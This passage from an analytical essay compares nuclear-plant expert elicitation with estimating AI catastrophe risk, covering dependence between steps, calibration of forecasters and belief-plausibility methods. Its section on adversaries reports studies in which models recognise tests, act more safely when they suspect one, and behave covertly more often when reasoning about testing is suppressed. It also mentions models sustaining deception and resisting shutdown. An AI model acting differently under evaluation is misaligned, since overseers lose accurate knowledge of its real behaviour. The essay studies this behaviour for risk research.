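A more ordinary problem is the developer's conflict of interest. NUREG-1150's organisers tried, not always successfully, to keep people with a stake in the results off their panels. A developer that used its own model to assess that model would choose the evidence, the personas and the wording. It could also easily rerun the exercise until it got an acceptable answer, which no one could do with nine human experts. An outside evaluator could limit this by fixing the questions in advance, using models from several developers and publishing every run.

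Policymakers may trust human experts more than AI systems, even where the two are equally accurate, and Jackson and colleagues suggest combining them. One way would be to give AI panelists the questions first. Analysts could use the panelists' reasons to find and correct ambiguities, like the one about ransom payments, before asking human experts for the most important estimates.

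## Which conditions of the nuclear methods hold for AI catastrophe

A panel of people or language models can judge well only if its question and evidence allow it. Murray and colleagues use elicitation for the same reason nuclear analysts did: the path from an AI system's abilities to actual harm is too complex to calculate. But the nuclear panels worked under favourable conditions, and how far AI risk meets them depends on the danger. The table compares the nuclear panels with two AI dangers on these conditions, and the reasons are given below.

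| Condition | Nuclear panels | Cyberattacks using AI | AI escaping human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A precisely defined event | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| A nearly complete list of ways to fail | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Theory and partial data for the steps | Yes | Partly | Very little |
| A system that stays the same | Mostly | No | No |
| Nothing that reacts to being studied | Yes | No | No |
| Experts without a stake | Partly | Partly | Partly |
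| A community whose range of views is informative | Mostly | Partly | Doubtful |

### Defining the event and listing its causes

The first condition is the easiest to meet. The 2022 tournament counted deaths by a certain date, and Jackson and colleagues cite a California law that sets the threshold for catastrophic AI risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Deciding whether AI caused the harm is harder. Databases of software flaws, for example, usually do not record whether an AI system helped to exploit them.

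Listing the causes is a bigger problem. Nuclear engineers can specify and bound most of the ways a plant can fail, but general-purpose AI systems have too many uses and settings for analysts to do the same. Cybersecurity analysts at least have MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The 2026 workshop paper finds no equivalent for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control. If analysts model only some of the routes to a catastrophe, their total is a lower bound on the risk.

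Nuclear lists also had gaps. For example, only one NUREG-1150 expert considered flawed steam generator tubes. But engineers could look for omissions by checking the lists against a plant's drawings and operating records, and no such drawings exist for the ways an AI system might escape control.

### Theory and data for each step

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) compare AI with asteroids. No one has recorded an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have data on thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate. Seismologists extrapolate similarly with the Gutenberg-Richter relation.

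Narayanan and Kapoor see no such basis for AI. People have tried to reason from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these helps estimate how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but that comparison is much less reliable than the asteroid calculation and does not address loss of control.

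Engineers also know what each part of a reactor is for. AI developers instead adjust billions of numbers until a system performs well. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that this leaves developers without a full blueprint of how the system works. Developers therefore cannot draw a fault tree for an AI model as engineers can for a cooling system.

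Researchers can, however, measure some of the steps that could lead to an AI catastrophe. In randomised trials, they measure how much better novice hackers do with an AI system. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites one study in which AI models kept up a deception 85 percent of the time, and another in which they recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. But Lohn adds that nobody knows how a real crisis would unfold or how far leaders would follow an AI system's advice. The nuclear experiments with scale models also left a gap between the test and a real accident, but engineers could use physics to extrapolate the results to a full-size containment.

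Jackson and colleagues think analysts rely on elicitation partly because tests of AI systems are not good enough, and they want better tests and better elicitation. The NRC's staff had a similar worry about Yucca Mountain, where the project asked experts about buried volcanoes years before drilling for them.

### A system that changes

The NRC could check NUREG-1150's hot leg judgment against a simulation published 22 years later because Surry still had the same kind of pipes. By contrast, AI systems and the ways people use them change within months. Most risk models describe one attack on one set of defences, but real attackers and defenders keep adapting. Analysts may also lose their baseline, because the damage criminals would do without AI will become harder to estimate as criminals come to use it routinely.

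Nuclear estimates also go out of date. Earthquake estimates for eastern plants, for example, later rose. The workshop's remedy is to record every assumption and the evidence for it, and to revise the model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or a new type of attack. This would keep the estimates current, but each version might be out of date before anyone could test it.

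An estimate can also change the risk it describes. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, point out that if people overestimate a danger, they will probably work harder to prevent it. A high estimate may therefore have been reasonable even if no catastrophe follows. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by stating what they assume about future safety efforts, as the 2026 Delphi study did with its two scenarios.

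### Adversaries and systems that recognise tests

Attackers, unlike steel and magma, respond to an analyst's work. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a criminal whose first 100 phishing messages fail. If the attempts were independent, the 101st would be no more likely to succeed than the first, but the criminal has learned from the failures. A model that ignores this learning will underestimate the risk.

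AI systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, safety testing relies on the "silent assumption" that behaviour in a test is a reliable guide to behaviour in use.

Models can often recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests or from real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would pick out the test 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model from each of the three large American developers did better than its predecessors. The study did not examine whether models act on this ability.

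The evidence on whether they do is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of hazardous episodes when its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 percent when it did not. The other two open models in the study showed a difference in the same direction. If a model with these rates recognised one test in five, testers would measure an unsafe rate of

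0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 39% = 36%

which is close to the true 39 percent. If it recognised every test, they would measure 24 percent.

Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because a model might become suspicious mainly in episodes that are unusual in other ways. The researchers found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the right response to a test, then carried out the unsafe instruction anyway. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes stronger evidence from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research. A model behaved covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they introduced reasoning about being tested.

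### Experts' interests and the range of their views

NUREG-1150's panels did not fully exclude people with a stake in the results. In AI, some likely biases would raise risk estimates and others would lower them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who become AI researchers tend to believe that AI can change the world, and that forecasting attracts people who already worry about extinction. AI companies have commercial reasons to make their systems' risks look small.

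The workshop participants wanted independent evaluators, and opposed letting one organisation both work for a developer and audit it. They also considered an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which draws on many independent models. But they noted that governments have put pressure on the climate panel, and expected AI developers and governments to put pressure on an AI body too. The resulting biases would do more damage in AI than in reactor safety, because a biased claim about a pipe's strength is easier to check than one about AI risk.

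SSHAC aims to represent the informed technical community, which requires a community that shares relevant knowledge. Jackson and colleagues report that few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, though they expect this to improve.

A panel can be useful even when its experts disagree widely. The ten volcano experts' mean estimates for Yucca Mountain differed by a factor of 20. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' probabilities of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 percent, a factor of 48. But readers of the volcano study could trace a low estimate to a particular map or count of past eruptions. Readers of the tournament's written reasons can rarely trace an estimate this way. Narayanan and Kapoor found that those reasons were mostly speculation, without quantitative models.

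### When linked steps are treated as independent

Splitting a catastrophe into steps can make its probability easier to judge, but only if analysts account for how the steps depend on one another. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a 10 percent chance of success. If the steps were independent, the attack would succeed with probability 0.1³, or 0.1 percent.

Now suppose that the attackers' AI system may be strong or weak, and that this affects every step:

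| | Strong AI (20% likely) | Weak AI (80% likely) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step succeeds | 40% | 2.5% | 10% |
| All three steps succeed | 6.4% | 0.0016% | 1.3% |

Each step still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the attack is about 13 times as likely to succeed. An event tree would give the right answer if the experts judged each step assuming that the earlier ones had succeeded. Success at the first step makes it much more likely that the AI is strong, so the probability should rise from 10 to about 33 percent for the second step and to about 39 percent for the third. An expert who gives 10 percent for every step would underestimate the attack's chance of success.

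Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence, although this is "rarely justified". For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection.

The same problem affects safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards, each with a 10 percent chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion if they fail independently and one in ten if they always fail together. The actual figure could lie anywhere between. If there were a 1 percent chance of a condition that defeated all ten, the chance of total failure would be at least 1 percent, or 100 million times the independent figure. WASH-1400's estimate for three control rods had the same weakness on a smaller scale.

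Dung and Mai then compared seven methods for making AI systems behave as intended. They judged that six could fail if a system generalised from its training in dangerous ways. The three methods that need the fewest resources, including training on human feedback, shared almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is based on argument rather than failure data. Nuclear analysts also had few records of common cause failures, but they could inspect two generators for a shared fuel supply.

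Dependence can raise or lower the risk. It raises the probability that every safeguard fails together, but lowers the probability that at least one of several separate catastrophes happens. AI progress may also strengthen attackers and defenders at the same time.

Analysts can represent such links with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events that influence it. But the network requires many more judgments. If an event has ten yes-or-no causes, analysts need a probability for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of those causes. Even a simple model with ten uncertain quantities has 45 pairs that might be related, compared with 10 in a model with five. Standard networks also cannot represent feedback, such as defenders responding to an attack.

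### Short-term questions for testing AI experts

Cooke's calibration questions would be especially useful for AI because experts' answers differ so much. Good ones would have answers within a year or two and resemble steps in a risk model. For example:

| Question | Step it resembles | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| What will the best AI system score on a hacking benchmark in a year? | Whether the ability exists | Whether anyone misuses it |
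| How much will AI help novices in a planned hacking trial? | How much AI helps attackers | Targets that fight back |
| How many ransomware attacks will a national agency record next year? | How often attacks happen | Attacks larger than any so far |
| How often will a new model resist being shut down in tests? | Whether AI systems resist control | Behaviour outside tests |

These questions could expose badly overconfident experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in Steinhardt's experiment, some true benchmark scores fell in the "far right tail" of the forecasters' distributions.

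It is less clear that a good score identifies someone who can judge rare outcomes. Superforecasters earned their reputation in tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community, where their average error scores were 25 to 70 percent lower than those of rival groups. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) write that the organisers chose questions whose probabilities were likely to fall between 10 and 90 percent, so that skill would show. Two of the three helped lead the superforecasting research. They write that nobody had tested whether superforecasters' skill extends to very rare events, and they expect methods for improving forecasts to help less as events become rarer.

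Newer tests can have the same gap. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) uses a language model to write forecasting questions and tells it to choose ones where a good forecast would be between 5 and 95 percent. This makes the test efficient, but forecasters never have to distinguish 1 percent from 0.01 percent.

### What a hundred forecasts can show

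Organisers could instead ask about many unlikely events. Suppose an expert says that each of 100 independent events has a 1 percent chance, and none of them happens. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰:

| True rate | Chance that none of the 100 happens | Chance that exactly one happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

If an expert gives each of 100 independent events a 1 percent probability and none occurs, the expert could be right, or could be overestimating the risk tenfold or a hundredfold. Someone who had thought rates of 1 percent and 0.1 percent equally likely should now give the lower rate a probability of only about 71 percent. If one event had occurred, the evidence would favour the higher rate by about four to one. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence would require about 3,000 independent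 events, none of which occurred. Real questions about AI are related, so 100 of them provide less information than 100 independent events.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point with two imaginary forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. They estimate that it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the unrestricted forecaster had the better score under a common scoring rule. The number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, but the intelligence tournaments included only a little over 400 in four years.

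The scoring rule can also push estimates up. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens, while the penalty for overestimating a rare event's probability is small. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an unsure forecaster therefore has a reason to report the high end of her range.

Near misses could provide more information than forecasts of events that never happen, as the German shutdown failure did for the Lewis Committee. Jackson and colleagues note that AI near misses are poorly documented, and participants in their workshop discussed a confidential reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation.

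The workshop also proposed checks that do not need a catastrophe. Analysts can change one input to see whether the result depends on it, or compare the estimate for a single step with the result of a trial. They can also build several different models and see whether all of them rank the safeguards in the same order, even if their estimates of total risk differ. Such checks can reveal a fragile model, but models that agree may share an error, like the computer codes used to judge the hot leg.

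### Belief and plausibility instead of one probability

If nobody can test such small probabilities, experts could state their ignorance separately from their estimates. Lohn, who also co-wrote the workshop paper, proposes this in a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Lohn argues that a single figure does not show whether an expert has strong evidence or hardly any. "P(doom)" in the brief's title is shorthand for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe.

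Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You can be certain of a star on only one side in six, so your *belief* in rolling a star is 17 percent. Up to four sides could have stars, so the *plausibility* of a star is 67 percent. If you assume the hidden sides have stars in the same proportion as the visible ones, the *probability* is 33 percent. The gap between belief and plausibility measures your ignorance, and it closes once you have seen every side.

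For AI, an expert would divide 100 percent among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it will not (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Then

belief = *C*, plausibility = *C* + *I*, probability = *C* ÷ (*C* + *N*)

Lohn applies this to the 2023 study in which worried participants gave a probability of 25 percent and sceptics gave 0.1 percent:

| | *C* | *N* | *I* | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
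| Worried participants | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |

In this invented case, both groups have equally little evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about how much evidence there is against it. Lohn doubts that this describes the real groups, whose arguments suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe. But nobody asked them the questions that would show whether they did.

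The method also needs a rule for combining experts. Dempster's rule and Yager's rule both multiply the experts' figures, and both suit experts with independent evidence. Where the experts contradict each other, Dempster's rule rescales the remaining figures to total 100 percent, while Yager's adds the conflict to ignorance. For experts who have read the same evidence, Lohn suggests a form of geometric pooling. Suppose one expert is 15 percent certain of a catastrophe and another is 20 percent certain:

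| What the rest of each answer means | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4% | 4% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 8% | 58% |
| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Geometric pool | 5% | 75% |

The combined belief varies by a factor of ten, so the choice of rule and interpretation matters as much as the choice of average did for the pipe experts. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and conflicting results, and that belief and plausibility are as hard to elicit accurately as probabilities. Analysts have also had less practice with them. He recommends them mainly because they make it clearer what experts know.

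### Decisions imply probabilities anyway

Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would prevent a $100 billion catastrophe. If only the expected cost matters, the safeguard is worth buying when the probability of the catastrophe is above 1 percent. An official who hears that belief is 0.1 percent and plausibility is 99.7 percent still has to decide whether to buy it, and in doing so treats the probability as either above or below 1 percent.

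Tetlock and colleagues disagreed with critics who wanted to guard against extreme risks without estimating their probabilities. They argued that if any story about a disaster were enough to justify precautions, people could block genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider with a worst-case scenario. Anyone who dismisses some of these stories as too far-fetched is already judging how probable they are.

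According to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, subjective probabilities only have to be consistent with one another, and people can multiply them by the value of each outcome. But consistency is a weak requirement, since two officials with consistent beliefs could put the risk of catastrophe at very different levels, one at 0.1 percent and the other at 90 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government needs more than consistency before it restricts people's freedom, because it has to explain its reasons to citizens who may reasonably disagree. A government also has to justify the consequences of doing nothing, so their objection is a better argument for publishing the reasons behind a number than for avoiding numbers.

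Lohn's proposal is compatible with this reply, since he wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities and also ask about the evidence for a catastrophe and the evidence against it. The extra answers matter most when a decision can wait for more research. An expert who gives a probability of 25 percent may know everything relevant, like someone betting on a fair four-sided die, or almost nothing, and research could change the estimate only in the second case. NUREG-1150's experts conveyed similar information within ordinary probability theory by giving distributions for the chance that a pipe would break. Lohn considers distributions better than single figures, but thinks they often impose a shape that the evidence does not justify.

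Replacing numbers with words or a few broad categories also made geopolitical forecasts less accurate, according to research reported by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. The loss of accuracy was especially large for very rare events, such as mass atrocities.

Still, some purposes need little precision. Rowe and Beard point out that groups that want to work together may need only a bound they all accept. But ranges are easy to misread. One study gave a 90 percent confidence range of 0.001 to 7 percent for the yearly probability of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Rowe and Beard argue that an upper limit of 7 percent a year is itself a reason to take the danger seriously, though readers might ignore such a wide range because it seems to show that nobody knows anything.
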